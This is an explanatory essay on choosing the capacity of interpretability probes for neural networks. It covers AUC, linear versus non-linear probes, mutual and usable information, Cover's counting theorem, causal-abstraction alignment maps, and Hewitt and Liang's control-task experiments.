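# Choosing the smallest reliable non-linear probe: probe capacity, reliability across seeds, and interpretability

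## What a probe is and why its size matters

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another list, which is the network's activation at that layer for that input. An activation may hold 64 numbers in a small network and several thousand in a large language model. Training, rather than a designer, determines what these numbers stand for, and a person who looks at them directly learns almost nothing.

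A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to test whether a property of the input can be read from them. To test for past tense, for example, a researcher runs several thousand sentences through the network, stores one layer's activation for each, and labels each sentence as past tense or not. Training then adjusts only the probe's weights, leaving the network's frozen, until past-tense sentences get higher scores than the rest. If the probe also separates new sentences this way, the property counts as decodable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, treats decodability as a correlation, which does not show that the network relies on the property.

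A flexible probe can memorise the sentences it was trained on, so researchers test it on new ones. They fit the probe on one part of the labelled activations (the training set), often use a second part (the validation set) to choose settings such as the probe's size, and report results on a test set not used for either step. Training also involves randomness. A number called the seed determines the probe's random initial weights and the order of the training examples, so two probes trained on identical data with different seeds can differ considerably in quality.

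A common measure of quality is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve in question plots true positives against false positives, but a definition through pairs is easier to work with. Call an example with the property a positive and one without it a negative. The AUC is the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative, with a tie counting one half. For P positives and N negatives,

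AUC = (pairs in which the positive scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (P × N).

An AUC of 1.0 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is what random guessing would give. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is more familiar but misleading when one class is rare. If nine examples in ten are negative, a probe that labels every example negative is 90% accurate, but its AUC is 0.5. *One axis and two features*, a write-up of an interpretability puzzle set by the AI safety organisation BlueDot, gives this as one reason to prefer AUC. The other is that AUC does not depend on the threshold between yes and no.

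### Linear, MLP and quadratic probes

Write x for an activation and s(x) for the score that a probe assigns to it. A linear probe computes a weighted sum plus a constant:

s(x) = w·x + b.

The product w·x is the sum of the numbers in x, each multiplied by its own weight. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far x lies along it.

An MLP probe (for "multilayer perceptron") puts one or more layers of non-linear units between the activation and the score. With a single hidden layer of k units it computes

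s(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₖ·ReLU(wₖ·x + bₖ) + c,

where ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The number k is the probe's width.

A quadratic probe adds squares and products of the numbers in x:

s(x) = xᵀAx + w·x + b.

The table A holds one weight for every pair of entries, so the first term is a weighted sum of all the products xᵢxⱼ, including the squares.

A probe's size can mean, among other things, its number of adjustable parameters or its capacity, the range of input-to-label functions that its family can fit. Capacity usually matters more, and parameter count is only a rough guide to it. For an activation of 64 numbers, a linear probe has 65 parameters, an MLP probe of width two has 133, and a quadratic probe has 2,145. The quadratic probe has about sixteen times as many parameters as the MLP probe, yet each family can fit functions that the other cannot.

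### An example with three clusters

These differences can show up even in one dimension. Let u be the position of an activation along a line. All positives are at u = 0, half of the negatives are at u = −1, and the other half are at u = +1. With four positives and four negatives, there are 16 positive-negative pairs to compare.

| Score | at u = −1 | at u = 0 | at u = +1 | Pairs won | Pairs tied | Pairs lost | AUC |
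|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u (linear) | −1 | 0 | +1 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.5 |
| −ReLU(u) (one unit) | 0 | 0 | −1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.75 |
| −ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) (two units) | −1 | 0 | −1 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

No linear score does better than 0.5. With a positive weight, the score ranks the four positives above the two negatives on the left (4 × 2 = 8 pairs) but below the two on the right (the other 8 pairs), so it orders 8 of the 16 pairs correctly. A negative weight swaps the sides, and a weight of zero ties all 16 pairs.

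One ReLU unit without a bias term flattens the left side, so the positives tie with the left-hand negatives and score above the right-hand ones. The AUC is therefore (8 + ½ × 8)/16 = 0.75. Adding a bias moves the bend but does not raise the AUC, because the output of a single unit still only rises, or only falls, as u grows, so the middle cluster can never score above both of its neighbours. With two units, one facing each way, the score becomes −|u|, the negative of the distance from zero, and every positive scores above every negative. A quadratic probe achieves the same separation with −u².

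A linear classifier can do better than chance on accuracy even when its AUC is 0.5. If it answers "positive" whenever u is below one half, it classifies the positives and the right-hand negatives correctly, for an accuracy of 75%. The AUC is at chance because it averages over all thresholds, and the errors on the left-hand negatives offset the successes on the right-hand ones.

Training may not find a perfect width-two probe even when one exists. If both units start out facing right, each outputs zero for every example at u = −1, so training gets no signal from those examples to turn either unit around. That run can end at an AUC of 0.75 while another seed reaches 1.0. A researcher may therefore want to know the success rate, which is the share of seeds that reach an AUC threshold stated in advance.

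A similar arrangement appeared in the BlueDot puzzle's text classifier. Texts that mention a country lay near zero along one direction, and other texts lay farther out on both sides. *One axis and two features* reports an AUC of 0.487 for a linear "country" probe and 0.987 for an MLP probe with one hidden layer.

### Two readings of a high AUC

When a non-linear probe succeeds where a linear one fails, the network may represent the property in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. Or the network may represent other things, from which the probe computes the property itself. Barez and colleagues describe both possibilities and add a worse version of the second, in which a highly flexible probe fits noise and the test set is too small to reveal it.

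To illustrate the second reading, imagine a network that takes a picture of two numbers and outputs a picture of their sum. Early layers recognise the digits, middle layers do the addition, and late layers draw the answer. A researcher wants to know at which layer the network has computed whether the sum is odd. Suppose that an early layer, before any addition, holds a 1 for each odd number and a 0 for each even one. The sum is odd when exactly one of the two entries is 1. Adding the entries and subtracting one therefore gives 0 when the sum is odd, and −1 (both numbers even) or +1 (both odd) when it is even.

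This is the same situation as the three clusters. A linear probe has an AUC of 0.5 at the early layer, and its score rises only at the layer where the network has computed the answer. An MLP probe of width two reaches 1.0 several layers before that, because it computes the sum itself from information already present in the earlier layer. A researcher who used only the MLP probe would conclude that the network does the addition earlier than it does.

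It is just as easy to argue for the first reading. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, point out that networks are highly non-linear and that training pushes a classifier to make classes linearly separable only at its last layer, so earlier layers may well represent properties in other forms. "Country" in the BlueDot classifier seems to be an example, since no simple logical combination of two other features predicted it better than chance. The geometry and the AUC are nearly the same as in the calculator, so neither is enough to distinguish the two situations. Researchers have debated real cases of this kind, including Othello-GPT, a language model trained on the moves of a board game. Decoding the board state from that model at first seemed to require MLP probes.

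Davies and Khakzar also describe an extreme case of the second reading. Some image-captioning systems train a large language model to write captions from the output of a frozen vision network. The language model is formally a probe, since it is a classifier trained on frozen activations, but its fluent captions don't show that the vision network can write.

### Early choices of probe

In the critical review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces probing to two 2015 studies, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, that trained classifiers on fixed word vectors. Researchers soon disagreed about how large the classifier should be.

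Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, studied image recognition using only linear probes. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network without disturbing it. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, the share of validation images that the probe misclassified fell almost monotonically, from 99% at the raw input to 31% at the last block they measured. No layer can add information about the label that its input lacked, so the error fell because deeper layers hold the same information, or less of it, in a form that a weighted sum can use.

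Alain and Bengio stayed with linear probes partly for practical reasons. Fitting a linear probe with the standard loss is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in an inferior solution and the seed hardly matters. People had suggested multi-layer probes to them several times. They replied that such probes give up convexity, and they thought it was too early to start using them.

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, studied encoders, networks that turn a sentence into a single vector, with ten tasks of 100,000 training sentences each. They made the training sets this large so they could train larger classifiers, in case the encoders held the relevant properties non-linearly. Their standard probe was an MLP whose width (50, 100 or 200) they chose on the validation set.

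On most tasks a linear probe came close to the MLP probe despite its smaller capacity, and on one, naming which of 1,000 words a sentence contains, it did consistently better. For a good encoder trained to translate English into French, the MLP probe beat the linear probe by more than three percentage points on three tasks: judging the depth of a sentence's parse tree (51.7% against 45.7%), spotting a sentence in which one word had been swapped for another (73.2% against 69.9%), and spotting two clauses in reversed order (75.4% against 71.8%). Conneau and colleagues observe that these tasks arguably require the most nuanced linguistic knowledge. This pattern is equally consistent with either encoders storing subtle properties non-linearly or the probe doing more of the computation itself on hard tasks.

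The swapped-word result is harder to attribute to what the encoder learned because the same encoder with random, untrained weights scored 73.3% with the MLP probe and 73.0% with the linear one. Training on translation did not raise the MLP probe's score, and it lowered the linear probe's by about three points. The tables give one figure per task with no spread over seeds, so small gaps should be read with some caution.

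### Three reasons for a small probe

People usually recommend small probes for one of three reasons. The first is attribution, since the less a probe can compute, the more of its success can be credited to the network. Belinkov cites Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, who raised an early concern that a complex probe may infer features the network itself never uses. The second is transparency, or how fully a person can state the function a probe computes from its trained weights. The third is overfitting, where the probe memorises its training examples and then does badly on new ones. Control tasks, which train a probe on randomly assigned labels, measure how much it can memorise.

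One small probe often cannot serve all three purposes. More data, for instance, reduces overfitting but does not help with attribution. Trained on a million calculator images, the width-two probe will learn the general rule and rank the test set perfectly. It will also be transparent, since its weights show that it computes the distance from zero. But it will still be doing the addition for the network, so its success does not show that the network adds.

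Even a linear probe can be very large and hard to interpret. Early layers of Inception v3, another image classifier, produce a few million numbers per image, and Alain and Bengio note that a single linear probe on them can take up several gigabytes. Fearing that such probes would overfit, they kept only 1,000 randomly chosen numbers per layer. According to a research abstract listed by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, linear probes can also have complicated geometric interpretations and exploit spurious correlations. The proposed method rewrites a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten activations, which would be unnecessary if the direction were already easy to interpret.

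Linear probes can mislead even when used for attribution, the purpose for which they have the best reputation. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that passing the images through untrained, random layers cut the linear probe's error from 8% to 2%. Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, trained a linear probe to read sentiment from Gemma 3 1B, a small language model. The probe classified every held-out example correctly at the input embedding, before the first layer. Although the probe was about as small as a probe can be, its perfect score gives no information about what the model computes.

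## Theoretical arguments about what a successful probe shows

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex it is. Probing is usually described as finding out how much information an activation holds about a property, and they start by making that description exact.

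### Probing as a measurement of information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. Write Y for the label of a random example and R for its activation. The entropy H(Y) is the average uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activation. For a yes/no label with equal shares of each answer, it is 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(Y|R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has seen the activation and can draw every possible inference from it. The mutual information is the difference:

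I(Y;R) = H(Y) − H(Y|R).

Nobody can calculate H(Y|R) directly, because it depends on the true probability of each label given each activation. A probe estimates those probabilities. Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability it gave to the correct label. No estimates can give a lower average than the true probabilities, so the cross-entropy is at least H(Y|R). H(Y) minus the cross-entropy is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information I(Y;R), and the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the tightest bound.

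Pimentel and colleagues tried this on parts of speech in eleven languages, using activations from multilingual BERT, a language model. For English, the entropy of the labels was 3.61 bits and the best probe had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, so the activations held at least 3.38 bits of information about a word's part of speech, apart from sampling error. A simpler probe with a cross-entropy of, say, 0.60 bits would have given a lower bound of 3.01 bits. On this view, a researcher who prefers the simpler probe only underestimates the information in the activations.

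Pimentel and colleagues also rejected the distinction between a network encoding a property and a probe learning the task, because a probe can learn the task from activations only to the extent that the activations hold the information. They headed the passage "Bigger Probes are Better", but their argument supports choosing the probe that does best on new examples. A large probe that memorises its training set would be rejected for its high cross-entropy on those examples. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes of varying depth and width and kept the one that did best on the validation set.

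The rule that the best probe is the one with the tightest estimate fits poorly with some of the questions probes are meant to answer. One example is *intrinsic probing*, which aims to find the individual neurons that hold a property. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) follows the rule, but acknowledges that it doesn't quite match the goal of finding out how a network arranges the property.

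### Why no layer can add information

A network computes its activation from the input S and nothing else. For someone who already has S, the activation is no further help in predicting the label, so I(Y;R|S) = 0. There are two ways to split the information that S and R jointly hold about Y:

I(Y;S,R) = I(Y;S) + I(Y;R|S) = I(Y;R) + I(Y;S|R).

The term I(Y;R|S) is zero and I(Y;S|R) cannot be negative, so I(Y;R) ≤ I(Y;S), which is the data-processing inequality. An activation can't hold more information about a label than the input does, and a later layer can't hold more than an earlier one.

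Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT never produces the same activation for two different sentences. They consider this a mild assumption because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors of real numbers, which makes an exact coincidence vanishingly unlikely. If it holds, the sentence can be recovered from BERT's activations, so they hold exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself.

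This makes mutual information a poor account of what it means for a network to represent something. By that measure, an untrained network that keeps its inputs distinct represents a sentence's tense as fully as a trained one does, and so does a text file containing the sentence. Every layer that keeps the inputs distinct gets the same score. Leung's sentiment probe was perfect before the first layer of Gemma 3 1B, as one would expect if the information is already in the words. Pimentel and colleagues reach the same conclusion, writing that perfect probes would yield insights into language but none into the network.

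Networks can also encode information that doesn't help with their task. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on datasets where every example had the same value of some property. Encoding that property could not help with the task, yet a probe could still learn to predict it from the models' activations.

Real probes are imperfect, as experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show. They compared BERT with fastText, a set of fixed word vectors that ignore context. If BERT's activations identify the word, they must hold at least as much information as its fastText vector. Yet in six of the eleven languages, the estimated information was higher for fastText. In Turkish, for example, the best probe had a cross-entropy of 0.36 bits on BERT and 0.23 bits on fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute these impossible results to the difficulty of learning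 the necessary functions from a finite training set. Their estimates therefore partly measured how hard the information was to extract, even though they had tried to use the best possible probes. They called for a rigorous definition of *ease of extraction* but did not offer one. One candidate is description length, which counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations.

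### Usable information

Another candidate, which Pimentel and colleagues mention in a footnote, comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They define information relative to a set V of predictors, called the predictive family. V might contain all linear probes, for example, or all MLP probes of width two. Let H_V(Y|R) be the lowest expected cross-entropy that members of V can reach, or approach, when they receive the activation, and H_V(Y) the lowest when they receive nothing. The usable information, or V-information, is

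I_V(R→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|R).

The only condition on V is that a predictor must be able to ignore its input, which ensures that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which holds the same mutual information as the plain text because unlimited computation could decrypt it. But a reader who can't decrypt the message gets almost nothing from it, so decryption creates usable information for that reader.

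The calculator network described earlier is small enough to work out in full. Its early layer holds p and q, each equal to 1 if the corresponding number is odd and 0 if it is even. Suppose all four combinations are equally common, so that the label, whether the sum is odd, has an entropy of 1 bit. Let the next layer keep p and q and add a third value, h = ReLU(p + q − 1), which is 1 when both numbers are odd and 0 otherwise.

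| Predictive family | Usable bits in (p, q) | Usable bits in (p, q, h) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0 | 1 |
| MLP probes with one ReLU unit | 0.31 | 1 |
| MLP probes with two ReLU units | 1 | 1 |
| All functions | 1 | 1 |

At the early layer, a linear probe can do no better than answer "50%" every time, which leaves the full bit of uncertainty. A single ReLU unit can pick out one corner, such as "both even", and classify it correctly. Two of the other three combinations have an odd sum, so the best answer for those three is a two-thirds probability of "odd", and the average cross-entropy over all four is 0.69 bits. Two units solve the problem. At the next layer a linear probe solves it too, because p + q − 2h is 1 when the sum is odd and 0 when it is even. The mutual information is 1 bit at both layers (last row), but the usable information for linear probes rises from 0 to 1 bit.

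This restores the idea that the network does something between the two layers, but it requires choosing V. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that an activation can encode a label in a highly non-linear form and so have high total but low usable information about it. Low usable information may therefore only reflect a narrow choice of V.

One might choose V by asking what the rest of the network can use. Pimentel and colleagues accept that simple probes may reveal whether information is structured in a way that later computations can use. The next layer usually starts with weighted sums, which many people would take as an argument for linear probes, but it also applies non-linear units to those sums. In the calculator, the next layer could compute both units of the width-two probe. If V includes everything that the next layer can compute,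 we credit the early layer with computation that the network has not yet done.

A statistical argument also favors a small V. Xu and colleagues prove a bound that, with high probability, limits the error in estimating usable information from N examples. The bound is the sum of two terms. One grows with the complexity of V and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and the other depends on N and on how extreme the predicted probabilities can be. A small V therefore gives a tighter bound, but the bound is often too loose to be useful at the scale of a probing study. With 2,400 examples and no predicted probability below 1%, the second term alone is about 0.66 bits at 90% confidence, while a balanced yes/no label has only 1 bit of information.

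The usable-information account also allows a probe to learn from the correct labels. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tried to remove that source of doubt by training a language model further with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are correct. One version of OLMo-2 rose from 20.5% accuracy on arithmetic problems to as much as 68.5% after training on prompts that contained an instruction to solve a maths problem but had random tokens in place of the question. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The 68.5% figure is the best of 32 runs. The method also changes the network's weights, so it measures what more training could bring out of a model, not what a frozen activation holds.

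### The three terms in a probe's cross-entropy

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the question that Pimentel and colleagues had dismissed. They rearranged the same equations to give

cross-entropy = H(Y) − I(Y;R) + KL(p‖q).

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of bits added to a probe's loss because its probabilities q differ from the true probabilities p. It is zero only if q and p agree. For the calculator's early layer, the best linear probe gives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 bit, and a perfect width-two probe gives 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 bits.

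The label entropy H(Y) does not depend on the network or the probe, but it matters when comparing properties. A cross-entropy of 0.4 bits is close to failure for a property found in one of every nine examples, because the label entropy is only 0.5 bits. The same cross-entropy would be a good result for English parts of speech, which have a label entropy of 3.61 bits.

The mutual information I(Y;R) is the same for every probe trained on a given set of activations, so any difference in cross-entropy between two probes at the same layer comes entirely from the KL term. Anyone estimating I(Y;R) should therefore make the KL term as small as possible. Pimentel and colleagues recommend this, and Zhu and Rudzicz agree.

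If each layer keeps its inputs distinct, I(Y;R) is the same at every layer, so any difference in cross-entropy between layers comes from the KL term, which is the probe's own error. A fall in that term would explain the falling errors of Alain and Bengio's linear probes. A researcher who made the probes larger until the KL term vanished would get the same result at every layer and learn nothing about how accessible the network makes the information. A researcher studying accessibility therefore needs to measure the probe's error, although that error is a nuisance when estimating how much information there is.

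The equation also connects mutual information to usable information. If V can match the overall label frequencies, I_V(R→Y) is I(Y;R) minus the smallest KL term that V allows. A trained probe adds a further loss because its data were limited or its training stopped at a poor solution. The KL term depends on the probe family and the activations, while the further loss can vary with the seed. A single training run doesn't separate the two losses.

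According to Zhu and Rudzicz, a low cross-entropy can come either from informative activations or from a probe that has learned the task well. Since neither can be measured directly, they recommend comparing the probe with a control. One option is a control task, which uses random labels. Another is the *control function* proposed by Pimentel and colleagues, which keeps the true labels but replaces the activations with less informative ones. Zhu and Rudzicz show that, measured in cross-entropy, the two methods have almost the same error, which is a difference between two KL terms.

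They then compared the methods on part-of-speech tagging in three languages, using more than 10,000 probe configurations and averaging over four seeds. They report that the two criteria "highly agree", but the rank correlations were only 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They justify the claim by pointing out that accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion did not agree any better, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.18. The algebra supports near-equivalence better than these numbers do. Smaller probes were generally better by both criteria, with exceptions. For example, without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), probes with one hidden layer of 40 units did better.

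### A linear probe can be large

So far "linear" has stood for a restricted family, which it was for the calculator's two numbers. In a large language model it may hardly be a restriction on the training set at all. Take N training examples with d numbers in each activation. To give every example a score of the researcher's choice, a linear probe has to satisfy N equations of the form

w·xᵢ + b = target scoreᵢ.

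A linear probe has d + 1 adjustable numbers, the d weights and the constant. If the number of points N is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position, the probe can fit any targets exactly, including labels chosen by coin flips. "General position" means that no three points lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on up to the dimension of the space.

For larger N, a counting theorem gives the number of labellings that a linear probe can fit. Cover and Efron trace it to Steiner, who proved it in two and three dimensions in 1826, and Schläfli, who extended it to any dimension. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, applied it to pattern recognition. Of the 2^N ways to label N points in general position with two classes, a linear probe with a constant term can separate

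C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d)].

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding points one at a time. If a labelling of the first N points is separable, the new point can always take at least one of the two labels, the one for the side on which it falls. It can take either label if some separating boundary passes through it, since a slight shift of the boundary can put the point on either side. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point removes one dimension of freedom, so C(N, d − 1) labellings allow both labels. Hence C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1), and applying this rule repeatedly gives the sum above.

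For three points on a line, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 of the 8 labellings. The other two put the middle point in a different class from both neighbours, as in the three-cluster example. For the calculator's four combinations of p and q, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. The two that no linear probe can fit are "the sum is odd" and "the sum is even".

In a study with 2,400 training statements and activations of 5,120 numbers each, the probe has 5,121 parameters. Because it has more parameters than training statements, it can fit all 2^2,400 possible labellings if the activations are in general position. The table shows how the share of separable labellings changes as statements are added.

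| Training statements | Share of labellings a linear probe can fit |
|---|---|
| 2,400 | 100% |
| 5,121 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 99.2% |
| 10,242 | 50% |
| 10,500 | 0.6% |

The 50% point, which Cover calls the separating capacity, is at exactly twice the number of adjustable parameters. The study's 2,400 statements are far below it, so the probe could score perfectly on the training set whether the labels were "true" and "false" or pure noise. Only testing on new statements can distinguish the two cases, because a probe trained on noise labels should have an AUC of about 0.5 on new statements.

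The count ignores how large the weights must be. Separating two nearly identical statements with opposite labels may require enormous weights, which a penalty on weight size would prevent. A linear probe trained with such a penalty can therefore have much less capacity in practice than the theorem allows.

An MLP probe of width two would have 10,245 parameters on the same activations. It too could fit every labelling of the 2,400 statements, so training-set fit gives no reason to call one probe small and the other large. A non-linear probe can also have far less capacity than a linear one. Cover's result extends to curved boundaries, with the same capacity of two points per adjustable parameter. If a researcher reduces each activation to two numbers without using the labels, and then fits a quadratic probe, that probe has six parameters and a capacity of 12 points, compared with 10,242 for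 the linear probe on the full activation.

### The same problem with interventions

A probe's success is only a correlation, so many researchers turn to interventions, in which they change an activation and check whether the network's output changes as predicted. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the choice of probe still matters here, because the capacity problem returns in another form.

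They study *causal abstraction*, a framework for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. In one of their example tasks, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", which should be completed with "Juana". One possible algorithm stores the order of the names as a single yes/no variable and uses it to choose a name. To test whether a network works this way, a researcher needs to find that variable in its activations. The researcher uses an *alignment map*, a reversible function that converts a layer's activation into an equally long list of numbers, and assigns some of these numbers to the variable.

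The test runs the network on two sentences. It replaces the numbers assigned to the variable in the first sentence with those from the second, converts the result back into an activation, and runs the rest of the network from there. It also makes the same swap in the algorithm. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of cases in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Training adjusts the alignment map to maximize this accuracy, so the map has a capacity, as a probe does.

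Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect match always exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activation.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough width and depth for the algorithm's variables and the order in which it computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
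- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs a map that works like a lookup table. Because there are countably many inputs and uncountably many real numbers, the map can give each activation a list of new numbers in which each entry alone identifies the activation. Any part of the list then contains everything that the algorithm's variable could depend on. When a swap mixes entries from two inputs, it usually produces a list that no real input would have produced. The map can send this list back to any unused activation, and by the third assumption, one of these leads to the output the algorithm requires. Choosing that activation makes the match with the algorithm perfect, but the match is entirely due to how the map was constructed.

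Sutter and colleagues defend their assumptions. The second fails for some networks, since a ReLU can discard information, but they prove that transformers almost surely satisfy it before training if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in language models that cannot produce certain tokens. The theorem also shows only that a suitable map exists. It does not establish whether training would find that map or whether the map would work on new inputs.

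The experiments test whether training can find such maps. In the first set, a small MLP received two pairs of vectors and had to output true if both pairs matched or neither did. With linear maps, intervention accuracy for two plausible algorithms dropped sharply at the third layer, which would suggest that the relevant variables are easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect at every layer, so this difference disappeared. On a network with random, untrained weights, the most complex map exceeded 80%. This was the best result of five seeds, so it shows that training can find such a map, but not that it does so reliably. A third algorithm, which copies the first vector and works from that copy, stayed near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small for it.

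In the second set they used the task with the two names and the Pythia models, a family of language models with published versions from every stage of training. Only the 160-million and 410-million-parameter models learn the task, but non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size tested. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was close to perfect throughout training, although the model began to answer correctly only at around step 3,000. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

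The maps succeeded on test sentences that were not used in training, so they had not just memorised examples. But accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues used different names in the test sentences. This weakness did not show up when the test and training sentences drew on the same small stock of names.

### What a restriction on the map would have to justify

The obvious response is to allow only linear maps, as most researchers in this field already do. Sutter and colleagues point out that this assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store properties along directions or in flat subspaces of activation space. The restriction is reasonable if the hypothesis holds for the property in question, but otherwise the search may miss the property altogether. A researcher who has searched only with linear maps also can't cite the results as evidence that networks store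 properties linearly.

Independent evidence for the hypothesis is hard to interpret. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, though it cites small recurrent networks that do so when trained to repeat sequences of symbols. This gives some support for linear maps in language models, but the support would be stronger if researchers had searched as hard with non-linear maps as with linear ones. In neuroscience, where linear mappings between brain activity and models are also standard, critics have called them both too permissive and too restrictive.

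Linear maps can also give wrong answers. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some of them can link causally unrelated features so that they jointly imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case the map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations, a narrower class of linear maps, carry less of this risk but failed on tasks that needed more flexibility. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions does not determine where in the network a variable is represented.

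Sutter and colleagues consider another argument for linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the linear map's accuracy rose along with the model's own performance, while the eight-layer map was near perfect from the beginning. They share the intuition that the linear map was picking up what the model had learned, but say they cannot justify it formally. They also note that the linear map sometimes beat the model's own accuracy, so it may also have learned part of the task. They advise deciding case by case, and expecting a trade-off between accuracy and complexity wherever there is no good reason to assume linearity.

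## Experiments with random labels and measured probe complexity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Its experiments used a language model that is now old, but several later measures of probe complexity built on its results.

### How a control task works

In part-of-speech tagging, the probe receives the activation for one word in a sentence and chooses among 45 tags, such as "plural noun". For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and attached it to every occurrence of that word. If "run" gets the adjective tag, it has that tag in both "a long run" and "they run". They drew the tags in the same proportions as the real ones, so neither task is easier to get right by guessing.

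The control task gives unrelated tags to words with similar uses, so grammatical information doesn't help the probe predict them. The probe has to identify each word from its activation and memorise its tag. It can still do well on new sentences because most of their words also appear in the training sentences. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, so it is low for a probe that could have reached its real-task score by memorising a tag for each word.

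Hewitt and Liang also used a harder task, predicting dependency edges, in which the probe must find the word that a given word attaches to in the sentence's parse tree. In "the old dog barked", "old" attaches to "dog". The control version assigns each word one of three rules at random: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

The activations came from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model that reads sentences in both directions. The training data were 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English text.

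### Small and large probes on the same activations

The table shows four of the part-of-speech probes. The "rank 10" linear probe reduces the activation to ten weighted sums, then computes all 45 scores from them. The parameter counts are rounded and assume 1,024 numbers per activation.

| Probe | Parameters | Real tags (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, rank 10 | 10,700 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
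| Linear | 46,000 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 10 units | 10,700 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| MLP, 1,000 units | 1,070,000 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The four probes' accuracies differ by at most 0.3 points on real tags but range from 64.0% to 92.8% on the control task. The MLP probe with 1,000 units gained only 0.1 points over the linear probe on real tags, though it could memorise far more. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this extra capacity may explain the gain. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units barely lowered accuracy on real tags but lowered control accuracy by 12 points.

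The two smallest probes are nearly identical apart from the ReLU that the MLP probe applies to its ten weighted sums. The ReLU added 0.2 points on real tags and 16.6 points on the control task. The ten-unit MLP probe also memorised more than the full linear probe, which has four times as many parameters, so measuring size by parameter count would rank these probes in the wrong order.

Hewitt and Liang tried several other ways to restrict a probe. Dropout, which randomly sets some inputs and hidden units to zero during training, was the most popular at the time, but it did not reliably help. At a rate of 0.4, it lowered selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1 for the MLP probe with one hidden layer and from 4.2 to 3.4 for the one with two. Stopping training early made little difference to part-of-speech tagging. Training on fewer sentences raised selectivity on part-of-speech tagging but lowered accuracy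 too much on dependency edges. Weight decay worked well at some settings, but nothing indicated in advance which ones.

Hewitt and Liang also trained ten linear probes and ten MLP probes and compared their mistakes. The MLP probes were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", but they often tagged singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural proper nouns. Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that the MLP probes detect "looks plural" and "is a proper noun" separately and combine them. If so, the mistake comes from the probes' computation and is not evidence about ELMo.

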